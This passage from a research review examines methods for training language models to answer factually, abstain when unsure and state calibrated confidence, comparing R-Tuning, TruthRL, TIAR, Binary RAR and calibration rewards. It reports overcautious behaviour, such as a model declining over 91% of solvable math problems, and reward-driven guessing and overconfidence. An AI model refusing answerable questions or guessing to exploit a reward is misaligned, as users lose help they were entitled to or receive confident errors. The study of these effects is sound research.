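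The count only roughly indicates whether a sentence is true. Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, compared with 81% of those with a count of twenty or more. If Wikipedia often mentioned Varga and the Lenz footbridge together because she worked on it, the false claim that she designed it would receive a bonus. The true claim about Somogyi might receive a penalty.

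Even so, the sentence rewards helped. With Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy on five sets of short questions rose from 30.3% to 37.7%, compared with 32.6% without them. Averaging the sentence rewards over the whole response gave 35.5%, so attaching each reward to its own sentence helped. But the precision of the reasoning rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%. CorVer also penalizes declining to answer as much as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing, and Fan and colleagues don't report how often the models answered wrongly.

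The benefit of scoring the reasoning is less clear for long answers. When Wang and colleagues checked every claim in the chain of thought, results improved on questions about a supplied document but got worse on LongFact. They suspect the checker was counting tentative ideas as false claims, even when the model later corrected them. Penalizing those ideas could make a model less likely to reconsider its first guess.

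## Can training teach a model to say that it does not know?

When developers use rewards to train a model on short-answer questions, they have to decide how much reward "I don't know" earns. That amount determines how confident the model must be before a guess is worth making, so developers can in principle choose how cautious the model becomes.

### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, answering earns on average

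p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is above 0 only if p is above 0.5. If abstaining earns some other amount, a, then answering pays only if

2p − 1 > a, which means p > (1 + a) / 2

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0% |
| −0.5 | 25% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, where any guess scores better than abstaining. If a model is 60% sure that Pál Somogyi designed the Lenz footbridge, answering earns 0.2 on average. The model should name Somogyi if abstaining earns 0, but not if abstaining earns 0.5.

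A larger penalty for wrong answers has the same effect. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". Answering then pays exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Their paper gives 2 for 75%, but a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at 67%.)

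A penalty of 3 for wrong answers is equivalent to an abstention reward of 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from the rewards for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers (1, 0.5 and −1) and doubling the results gives 1, 0 and −3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation, so training is the same with either set of rewards.

Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question because the best behavior depends on it. When it isn't stated, a model that answers more often scores better under a small penalty for wrong answers, and one that abstains more often scores better under a large penalty. Stating the threshold could let a single model do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Most of the training methods below use one fixed threshold and don't state it.

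### R-Tuning

R-Tuning is an earlier approach that uses supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, built their training data from the model's own mistakes:

1. The model answers every training question once.
2. A program compares its answers with the reference answers.
3. Each training example contains the question, the reference answer and a prompt asking whether the model is sure.
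4. The example ends with "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it didn't.

After R-Tuning, the model answers a question and then completes the sentence "I am" with "sure" or "unsure". The training examples marked "unsure" still contain correct answers that the model probably didn't know, so R-Tuning still trains it on unfamiliar facts. But it makes only one pass through the data, and Gekhman and colleagues found that most of the harm from such facts came after many passes.

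Zhang, Diao and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when the answers a model is most confident in are mostly right. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9 with R-Tuning and 51.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. Most other gains were smaller, and on one set of unfamiliar subjects LLaMA-7B scored lower with R-Tuning (74.6) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1).

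After R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B also refused 96% of a set of questions with false premises, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a model that refused every question would score 100% on that test.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with the rewards 1, 0 and −1 to train two models on CRAG (a set of factual questions, not Corrective RAG). They then tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, and two sets of questions that require several steps, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They first released the paper in September 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

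They also tried a two-valued reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. To see why this removes abstention, suppose a model responds to one question four times, with one correct answer, one wrong answer and two abstentions:

| Response | Three-valued reward | Advantage | Two-valued reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.41 | −1 | −0.58 |
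| Each abstention | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

Under the two-valued reward, training makes both the abstentions and the wrong answer less likely. If none of the four responses is correct, they all earn −1 and the model learns nothing. This reward therefore never makes abstentions more likely. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer only 0.2% of CRAG questions when given retrieved passages.

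Under the three-valued reward, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones. Training therefore applies the 50% threshold to each question separately, without requiring anyone to label in advance what the model knows.

These are the results before and after TruthRL, as shares of all questions. The averages cover all four benchmarks:

| Model and test | Wrong | Correct | Declined |
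|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG, with retrieval | 43.5% → 19.4% | 48.8% → 56.6% | 7.7% → 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average, with retrieval | 54.1% → 18.8% | 37.7% → 44.4% | 8.2% → 36.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average, no retrieval | 53.1% → 20.5% | 32.1% → 31.0% | 14.8% → 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average, with retrieval | 46.5% → 14.6% | 38.6% → 37.6% | 14.9% → 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average, no retrieval | 61.4% → 12.9% | 22.7% → 18.6% | 15.9% → 68.5% |

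In the first row, which is the most favorable, wrong answers fell by 24.1 points, while correct answers rose by 7.8 and abstentions by 16.3. On balance, about a third of the removed errors became correct answers. On average with retrieval, about a fifth of Llama's removed errors became correct answers, and none of Qwen's did. Without retrieval, both models replaced errors with abstentions and also lost some correct answers. Such training can make a model better at using passages that contain the answer, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

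The gain in correct answers doesn't come from the reward for abstaining. With the two-valued reward, Llama answered even more CRAG questions correctly, 60.3%, but got 39.5% wrong.

Wei, Yang and colleagues compared TruthRL with their own version of R-Tuning, for which they sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if none was correct. Their main measure is accuracy minus the wrong-answer rate. R-Tuning scored higher than TruthRL on this measure in two tests, both with Qwen and no retrieval. It scored −0.9 against TruthRL's −1.6 on Natural Questions, and −0.7 against −1.7 on MuSiQue.

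On Natural Questions, R-Tuning answered 24% of the questions and TruthRL 49%, and each got slightly under half of its answers right. A model that declined every question would score 0, which is higher than either of their scores. On CRAG, which supplied the training questions, TruthRL's Qwen model got 74% of its answers right. It had learned to decline doubtful questions on CRAG, but this ability carried over only partly to other questions.

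### Changing the reward for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues also trained Llama with abstention rewards of −0.5 and 0.5. These are the results on CRAG:

| Reward for abstaining | Expected threshold | Wrong | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 26.9% | 57.7% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 19.4% | 56.6% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 15.8% | 50.5% | 33.7% |

The model declined more questions as the reward rose, as the formula predicts. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 points and reduced correct answers by 6.1 points, so the model would have got about 63% of the extra declined questions right. That is within the 50% to 75% range expected when the threshold rises from 50% to 75%. For the increase from −0.5 to 0, the figure is only 13%, below the expected 25% to 50%. These estimates are rough because each row comes from a separately trained model.

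Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. However, their score also gives abstentions no credit, so it matches that reward. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with a reward of 0 scores 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Training a model to abstain can also make it abstain on subjects where it doesn't need to. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model trained with R-Tuning declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. With TruthRL, Llama's abstentions rose only from 0.7% to 2.7%, while its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

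The format of the training examples may explain much of that collapse. Ordinary fine-tuning on short answers also cut the model's math accuracy, to 16.3%. A third version, trained on the model's own written reasoning, including reasoning that ended in "I don't know", still solved 79.5% of the problems. So supervised examples of abstention don't always make a model refuse everything.

### Adjusting for the difficulty of the question

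*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) argues that a fixed reward of 0 for abstaining treats every question as equally difficult. Its method adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of the model's attempts at that question that are correct. The adjustment is +0.5 if one of four attempts is correct and −0.5 if three are.

The adjustment strengthens the push towards abstaining on hard questions and towards answering easy ones. The threshold stays at 50%, because both the adjustment and the advantage of abstaining under TruthRL are zero there. Pan, Zhao and colleagues add the adjustment after GRPO has normalized the rewards. When they changed the reward itself, the group's average reward rose on hard questions, which weakened the training signal from the few correct answers. Accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with TruthRL.

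TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises or missing information. Each method was trained only once. The benchmark's main measure, F1, is high if a model declines most of the questions it should and few others. On six representative datasets, Llama's F1 was higher with TIAR on four and lower on two, and most of the differences were under two points. Results this mixed could easily be due to chance. AbstentionBench also measures something slightly different from self-knowledge, since many of its questions have no good answer regardless of what the model knows.

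*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that search the web. It estimates how often an earlier version of the model answers each question correctly, then sets the reward for abstaining to one minus that fraction. During training, this reward falls if the model abstains too often and rises if it abstains too rarely.

### Binary RAR on short questions

Binary RAR gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore scores as well as declining only when the model is 100% certain to be right, so the reward alone would favor declining every question. Only the KL penalty for drifting from the original model discourages this.

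Even so, Qwen3-8B kept answering many questions. Its wrong-answer rate fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative reductions of 62% and 43%. The abstract's figures of 44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers are the differences in percentage points.

The trained model declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. It was selective about which questions it declined. On GPQA, abstentions rose by about 26 percentage points, while correct answers fell by about 5 points. If it had declined questions at random, correct answers would have fallen by about 13 points. On PopQA, 40.2% of the answers it did give were correct, up from 22.3% before training. On GPQA, that share rose to 60.9% from 49.4%.

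Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested the model with instructions to give its best guess every time. Training barely changed its accuracy under these instructions, from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. The trained model could still produce the answers it now withheld, but it hadn't learned new ones. This partly supports Liu and colleagues' objection that abstention hides errors without correcting them, although users still see far fewer wrong answers.

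### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. The user then decides how sure the model must be before relying on an answer, so the same model can serve a trivia player and a doctor.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) rewards a stated confidence q with log q if the answer is right and log(1 − q) if it is wrong. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the chance that the answer is right. For example, if that chance is 70%, stating 70% earns −0.61 on average, while stating 50% earns −0.69 and stating 90% earns −0.76.

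Llama-3-8B wrote its answers first, and the training changed only the confidence it stated afterwards. On TriviaQA, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 35 points to 2, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The chance that a correct answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%. Assigning confidence at random would give 50%.

The training carried over unevenly to new subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the gap fell from 45 points to 11. On CommonsenseQA, it stayed at about 29 points, although the model became better at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones.

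Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the answer and the confidence together. Their reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its true chance of being right, p, the average reward works out to p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score would be risky here. If it were added to the reward for a correct answer, a model that is 50% sure of its answer would earn −0.19 on average, but it could earn 0 by writing something certainly false and stating zero confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* avoids this problem because its reward can't change the answer.

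Damani, Puri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, sometimes removing the paragraphs it needed. They compared their reward with one for correct answers only:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Confidence gap | Accuracy, six other tests | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
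| Correct answers and confidence | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model's stated confidence less reliable on new tests. Rewarding both correct answers and accurate confidence made it more reliable, but still left a large gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy. On some of those tests, the model's confidences in several contradictory answers also added up to more than 100%.

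Neither method reduces the number of wrong answers directly. That happens only if a person or program withholds the answers with low confidence.

### Do the models become too cautious?

Some methods that train a model to say it does not know also make it give fewer correct answers. Without retrieval, Wei, Yang and colleagues' version of R-Tuning cut Qwen's average accuracy from 22.7% to 9.8%, a loss of more than half its correct answers. TruthRL cut it to 18.6%. Llama's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 19.9% with R-Tuning and to 31.0% with TruthRL. With Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B lost about one in eight of its correct answers on PopQA. In these tests, the reinforcement learning methods, TruthRL and Binary RAR, lost far fewer correct answers than R-Tuning, which uses supervised relabeling.

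A model can keep most of its correct answers without having become better at recognizing what it doesn't know. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, point out that even withholding answers at random lowers the wrong-answer rate. They filtered out the original model's least confident answers so that it answered as many questions as TruthRL, then compared the two.

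Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model would have got an average of 84.3% wrong. The figure was only 59.5% for a filter based on the probabilities of the words in the answer, and 84.6% for one that sampled several answers and checked whether they agreed in meaning. TruthRL still made fewer errors than the better filter, but only because it answered more questions correctly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy, using the same two-valued reward that removes abstention, and added a filter based on the model's internal activity. On the questions answered, the error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL and 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning. The advantage over TruthRL is small, and the filtered model did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. But a developer can adjust the filter at any time, instead of being limited to the fixed level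 of caution of a model trained to abstain.

Findings differ on how well the abstention reward controls how often a model declines to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing this reward gives direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucinations. Wei, Yang and colleagues' results on CRAG support this. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different abstention rewards, the share of questions it answered barely changed.

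*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) finds that a small model didn't apply the threshold question by question. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K with different penalties for wrong answers. With low penalties, the model still answered most of the problems it should have declined. With a penalty high enough that it should answer only when at least 90% confident, it declined even problems it had always solved before training. Its accuracy on the problems it answered had reached only about 80%, so answering lost points on average. The model seems to have responded to that average loss rather than to the difficulty of each problem.

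Stating the threshold in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, hasn't clearly solved this problem. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with stated thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested it at 65% and 85%. Twelve reinforcement learning runs produced no consistent gain, though each used only 504 questions, which may have been too few.

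A separate copy of the model, trained to judge whether an answer was right, worked better. With a filter based on its own confidence, the original model answered 20.2% of TriviaQA questions and got 23.0% of those wrong. With the trained copy as the filter, it answered 30.9% and got 14.5% of those wrong. The copy also beat the confidence filter on Natural Questions, which it hadn't been trained on, but declining every question would have scored higher.

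## Can a model judge its own claims well enough to be trained on that judgement?

When Terven and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model to judge answers, the copy caught errors better than the model's own confidence did. Most of the methods described so far rely on a model's judgment, but they need it to judge different things. Self-RAG's support token records whether a passage backs a sentence, and its retrieval token records whether to search. FactTune-MC and training to abstain depend on the model being able to tell whether a fact it remembers is right.

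A model can be good at checking a claim against a text in its prompt but bad at checking it without one. If the prompt includes the encyclopedia entry on the invented Lenz footbridge, even a small model can probably see that the entry credits Pál Somogyi, not Elin Varga. Without the entry, the model can check the name only against its own memory, which may be where the wrong name came from.

The methods also differ in what corrects a bad judgment. Self-RAG learns from GPT-4's labels, while R-Tuning and TruthRL compare the model's answers with reference answers. FactTune-MC trains on a model's confidence with no outside check, so misplaced confidence can do more harm there.

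### Checking a sentence against a passage

The critic that marked up Self-RAG's training data learned to copy GPT-4. Asai and colleagues held back some of GPT-4's labels and measured how often the critic predicted the same one. They also tried a smaller model, FLAN-3B, in the same role:

| Token group | Llama 2 7B (used) | FLAN-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 93.8% | 85.6% |
| Support | 93.5% | 73.1% |
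| Relevance | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Usefulness | 73.5% | 72.1% |

The paper's main text says agreement was above 90% for most groups, but the results show this for only two of the four.

A critic that copies GPT-4's mistakes gets credit for them, so agreement with GPT-4 doesn't measure accuracy. In the hand check, Asai and colleagues agreed with 18 of GPT-4's 20 support labels. If GPT-4 is right 90% of the time and the critic matches it 93.5% of the time, the critic could be right on anywhere from 83.5% to 96.5% of sentences, depending on whether the two differ mostly where GPT-4 is right or where it is wrong. Agreement can also be high because one label is common. If 80% of the test labels were "fully supported", a critic that always gave that label would agree with 80% of them.

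These figures also describe the critic, but in use the generator grades its own sentences. In the only direct test of the generator's tokens, annotators agreed with the support token 85% to 90% of the time. The test covered a sample of 50, so the true rates could easily be ten points lower.

Newer general-purpose models make errors at a similar rate. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), an annotator labeled 492 sentences from 100 summaries as faithful or unfaithful to the source document, without seeing the models' verdicts. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. Some of these disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes, since only one person did the labeling.

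If its errors are independent, a checker that misjudges 10% of sentences will judge every sentence correctly in only 35% of ten-sentence answers. Rewards that require every claim to pass are therefore more sensitive to checker errors than rewards based on the share of claims that pass.

A stronger checker would help, but cost is a problem. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared four recent models as judges of faithfulness against human labels on 648 texts. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the labels, even though the researchers had tuned the judge's instructions using DeepSeek V4 Pro. They found it too expensive to use for the whole study. Online reinforcement learning can require many thousands of verdicts, one for every answer the model writes during training.

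A model may have a further bias when it judges its own text. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. If the same bias raised every candidate's support score equally in Self-RAG's generator, the ranking of the candidates wouldn't change. But fewer unsupported sentences would get the "no support" label, so the stricter setting, which discards sentences with that label, would remove fewer of them.

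### Knowing when to search

The critic's 93.8% agreement on retrieval tokens says little about this ability, because GPT-4's labels took no account of what Llama 2 knew.

Other systems do try to search only when the model lacks the answer. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, January 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search. Eight were recently published methods. The other 27 were standard measures of uncertainty, such as mean entropy, which averages how unsure the model is about each token as it writes an answer. A small classifier turned each measure into a decision about whether to search.

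Every method used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and answered 500 questions from each of six sets. To measure self-knowledge, Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how well each method predicted which questions the model could answer without searching. The ranking score below is the chance that a method is more confident about a question the model gets right than about one it gets wrong, so 50% is no better than guessing. The figures are averages over the six sets:

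| Method | Accuracy | Ranking score | Model calls per question | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 32.8% | – | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 38.4% | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DRAGIN | 41.1% | 52% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| AdaptiveRAG | 40.3% | 60% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| SeaKR | 37.8% | 61% | 13.1 | 1.6 |
| Rowen Hybrid | 37.4% | 45% | 60.8 | 7.7 |
| Mean entropy | 39.2% | 68% | 1.9 | 0.8 |

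DRAGIN, which searches when the model is unsure of an important word, had the highest accuracy but almost no self-knowledge. Its accuracy probably comes from searching repeatedly. On the three sets of questions that need several steps of reasoning, it averaged 34.0%, compared with 29.6% for mean entropy, which allows only one search. On the three sets of simpler questions, mean entropy scored slightly higher, 48.7% to 48.1%, and used less than half as many model calls.

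Mean entropy's good results on efficiency also call for some caution. On the multi-step question sets, it triggered a search for at least 93% of questions, so it was barely selective. TriviaQA is a better test because searching often hurt accuracy there. The model answered 63.6% of questions correctly when it never searched and 61.0% when it always did. With mean entropy, it searched for 30% of questions and answered 65.0% correctly.

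SeaKR shows that ranking questions well isn't enough. It uses the model's internal activity, and on TriviaQA its ranking score of 78% was the best in the main comparison. But its cut-off was so strict that it searched for every question, even those the model could already answer. On one of the multi-step sets, its ranking score was 37%, which is worse than guessing.

The comparison probably makes the uncertainty measures look somewhat better than they are. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose which five of the 27 to highlight after seeing all the results on these tests, and they reported each measure with its best classifier. When they trained a classifier on one question set and used it on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but self-knowledge fell more. They tested only one model. They didn't include Self-RAG, so the study can't show how well its retrieval token would have ranked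 the same questions.

Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, repeated the exercise with newer models in July 2026, using the same six benchmarks. They asked each model for a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold, a program retrieved up to five passages and the model answered again:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Exact-match accuracy | Questions searched |
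|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 36% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88% | 38% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 23% | 75.9% |

All three models look very overconfident. Some of the gap between their confidence and their measured accuracy comes from the scoring, since exact match counts a correct answer as wrong if its wording differs from the reference. GPT-5.5 still searched for almost everything because its threshold was 1.0, so anything short of complete confidence triggered a search.

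Stated confidence helped somewhat in choosing when to search. Questions that benefited from a search had lower confidence than the others 62.8% of the time. The average word-overlap score (F1) was 0.483 when confidence determined which questions to search, 0.467 when the model always searched and 0.401 when it never did. Searching for the same number of questions, chosen at random, gave 0.459. Picking the better of the two outcomes for each question, which no real system can do, would have given 0.523.

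Not all of the 0.016 gain over always searching comes from choosing well when to search. On Natural Questions, GPT-5.5 searched for 98.8% of questions, yet it scored 0.034 higher than when it always searched. The six questions out of 500 that it answered without searching could account for at most 0.012 of that difference. The rest must come from something else, such as differences between the two sets of prompts or chance variation in the answers. Only three of the 18 comparisons with always searching were statistically significant, and in one of those always searching scored higher. When asked for a confidence first, the models read 20% fewer passages but used 28% more tokens overall.

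### Recognizing a wrong memory

Much of the optimism about models' self-knowledge goes back to Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had a model answer a question, asked it whether the answer was true, and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. Xie, Liu and Yao's *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes the work as showing that models could evaluate their own claims this way, and that their calibration improved when the prompt contained more worked examples. Tian and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as a reason to expect FactTune-MC's confidence scores to track whether claims were true.

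FactTune-MC, though, measures how far the model's sampled answers agree, rather than asking the model whether a claim is true. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested almost the same quantity in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They checked whether, for example, an answer that 70% of a model's samples agree on is right about 70% of the time. This held well for base models, which have had only pretraining, when they answered in a word or a sentence.

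Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from the pretraining loss. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's samples agree on an answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its most common answer on all such questions. Pretraining should produce this improvement if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its probability is divided among the possible answers. They prove one step of this argument and weaker versions of the others.

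The theory also predicts that calibration should fail when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the model usually can't tell in advance which answer it will reach and so can't make the correction. In tests, chain-of-thought reasoning did break calibration, and so did instruction tuning with reinforcement learning.

FactTune-MC's confidence score is probably more reliable for a base model like Llama-1, from which the original method sampled short answers, than for a finished chat model. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and reports that the base model was well calibrated for each wording of a question, while the chat model's answers depended more on the wording. The chat model's confidence in a claim would then depend more on how GPT-3.5 worded the claim as a question.

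Xie and colleagues offer an explanation for why reinforcement learning does this. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning train a model to match the frequencies in its data, whereas reinforcement learning trains it to maximise its average reward. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.6 to Somogyi having designed a bridge and 0.4 to Varga. Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate and that only a correct answer scores a point. If the model gives each name with the probability it assigns to it, it scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average. If it always names Somogyi, it averages 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time, and its samples no longer reflect its uncertainty. Xie and colleagues argue that DPO has a similar effect, because its loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens.

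Human preferences can add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work showing that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct, and that a model trained on those scores becomes overconfident.

So the confidence of today's chat models is usually badly calibrated, but it still contains information. Xie and colleagues asked five models to answer TriviaQA questions from memory and then asked each model whether its answer was correct. The confidence score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the total for "Yes" and "No":

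| Model | Accuracy | Ranking score | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 83% | 26 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 73% | 86% | 18 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 78% | 41 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 81% | 23 points |
| GLM-4 9B | 61% | 75% | 32 points |

Gemma 3 4B's confidence was off by 41 points on average, but a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 78% of the time.

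### When the samples repeat the same mistake

Suppose a model has learned from an old newspaper article that Varga designed the Lenz footbridge. FactTune-MC asks who designed it 20 times, and 18 of the answers name Varga. The claim scores 0.9. Here are two short biographies the model might have written, each with two claims:

| Biography | Claim | True? | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Varga was born in Győr. | Yes | 0.95 |
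| A | Varga designed the Lenz footbridge. | No | 0.90 |
| B | Varga was born in Győr. | Yes | 0.95 |
| B | The Lenz footbridge opened in 1974. | Yes | 0.60 |

Biography A averages 0.925 and biography B 0.775, so A becomes the preferred answer, and DPO then makes A's false claim more likely. A checker with the encyclopedia entry would have scored A at 0.5 and B at 1, making B the preferred answer. If a developer then used the tuned model to score answers for another round of training, perhaps 19 or 20 of its answers would name Varga, and the false claim would score even higher.

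Perfect calibration wouldn't prevent this. Among claims that a perfectly calibrated model scores at 0.9, one in ten is still false.

Errors like this aren't rare, and bigger models still make them. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, they found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of a bigger model's errors.

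Tan and colleagues also tested how well several methods could tell wrong answers from correct ones. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the samples differ in meaning, had ranking scores of 82% to 92% on errors that varied, but 36% to 54% on self-consistent errors. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, since an error that all the samples repeat looks as certain as a correct answer can. The other methods could have done better but also struggled. Asking Llama-3.1-8B whether its answer was true gave a ranking score of 76% on varying errors in science questions and 63% on self-consistent ones.

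The problem may be smaller for FactTune-MC than these numbers indicate. Tan and colleagues used chat models, whose samples tend to agree more, and a sampling temperature of 0.5, which makes samples more alike than the usual setting of 1. A base model sampled at a higher temperature would probably repeat itself less.

There is also a good argument that preference tuning can tolerate such errors. DPO uses only the order of two answers, so the scores don't have to be calibrated as long as they rank the more accurate answer higher more often than not. If a scorer gets 70 of 100 equally informative pairs right and its mistakes are random, the 30 wrong labels roughly cancel 30 of the right ones, and the other 40 still push the model towards accuracy.

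FactTune-MC mostly supports this argument, because it raised precision on both biographies and medical questions, although usually by less than FactTune-FS. But repeated mistakes aren't random. If the model is sure of a false claim about Varga, that claim gets a high score in every biography that contains it, and adding more pairs doesn't make the labels any better. Average precision can rise while such errors become more frequent. Tian and colleagues don't count consistently repeated errors separately from other incorrect claims, so their results can't show whether this happened.

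The ranking argument also doesn't cover a model's decision to search or abstain, which requires a cut-off as well as a ranking, as SeaKR's results on TriviaQA show. TruthRL uses reference answers to decide the reward, so training can correct a cut-off that is too strict or too loose, but FactTune-MC has no comparable way to correct one.

Using a second model as the scorer might help. Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. But FactTune-MC would need more than a new scorer. If the second model named Somogyi 18 times out of 20, the claim about Varga would still score 0.9, because the score measures only how often the samples agree with each other. The program would have to count only the samples that match the biography, and the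 claim would then score at most 0.1.

### Does training improve self-knowledge or only its expression?

A model might contain information about which of its answers are wrong but not use it when it writes. Training could then make the model say "I don't know" at better moments without changing its ability to recognize its errors. Alternatively, training could improve that ability.

Probes give some evidence that models have information about their errors that they don't use when judging their own answers. Tan and colleagues trained probes on models' internal activity to predict whether an answer was wrong. They trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the other, so that it couldn't succeed just by memorizing which topics were hard. On self-consistent errors, the probes did better than the models' own true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on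 science questions, the probe's ranking score was 73%, compared with 63% for the model's verdicts.

Supervised fine-tuning seems able to bring out some of this ability. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on correct answers to seven tasks and on examples in which the model judges whether an answer is right. For math and trivia, they trained on the model's own correct responses, which mostly preserved its style and abilities. Averaged over the seven tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 16.3 points to 3.4, and the ranking score rose from 80.6% to 87.9%. Training on the same data with GRPO or DPO made the model's confidence less reliable.

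The better ranking score is the more interesting result because it shows that the fine-tuned model had become better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Making a model less confident across the board can close the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it can't change which answers the model is most confident about. Whether the model gained a general ability is less clear, because the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests. It may have learned which kinds of question in those sets it tends to get wrong. The improvement still helped the model decide when to retrieve passages for TriviaQA. With 58% of the searches, it got 95% of the largest possible gain in accuracy.

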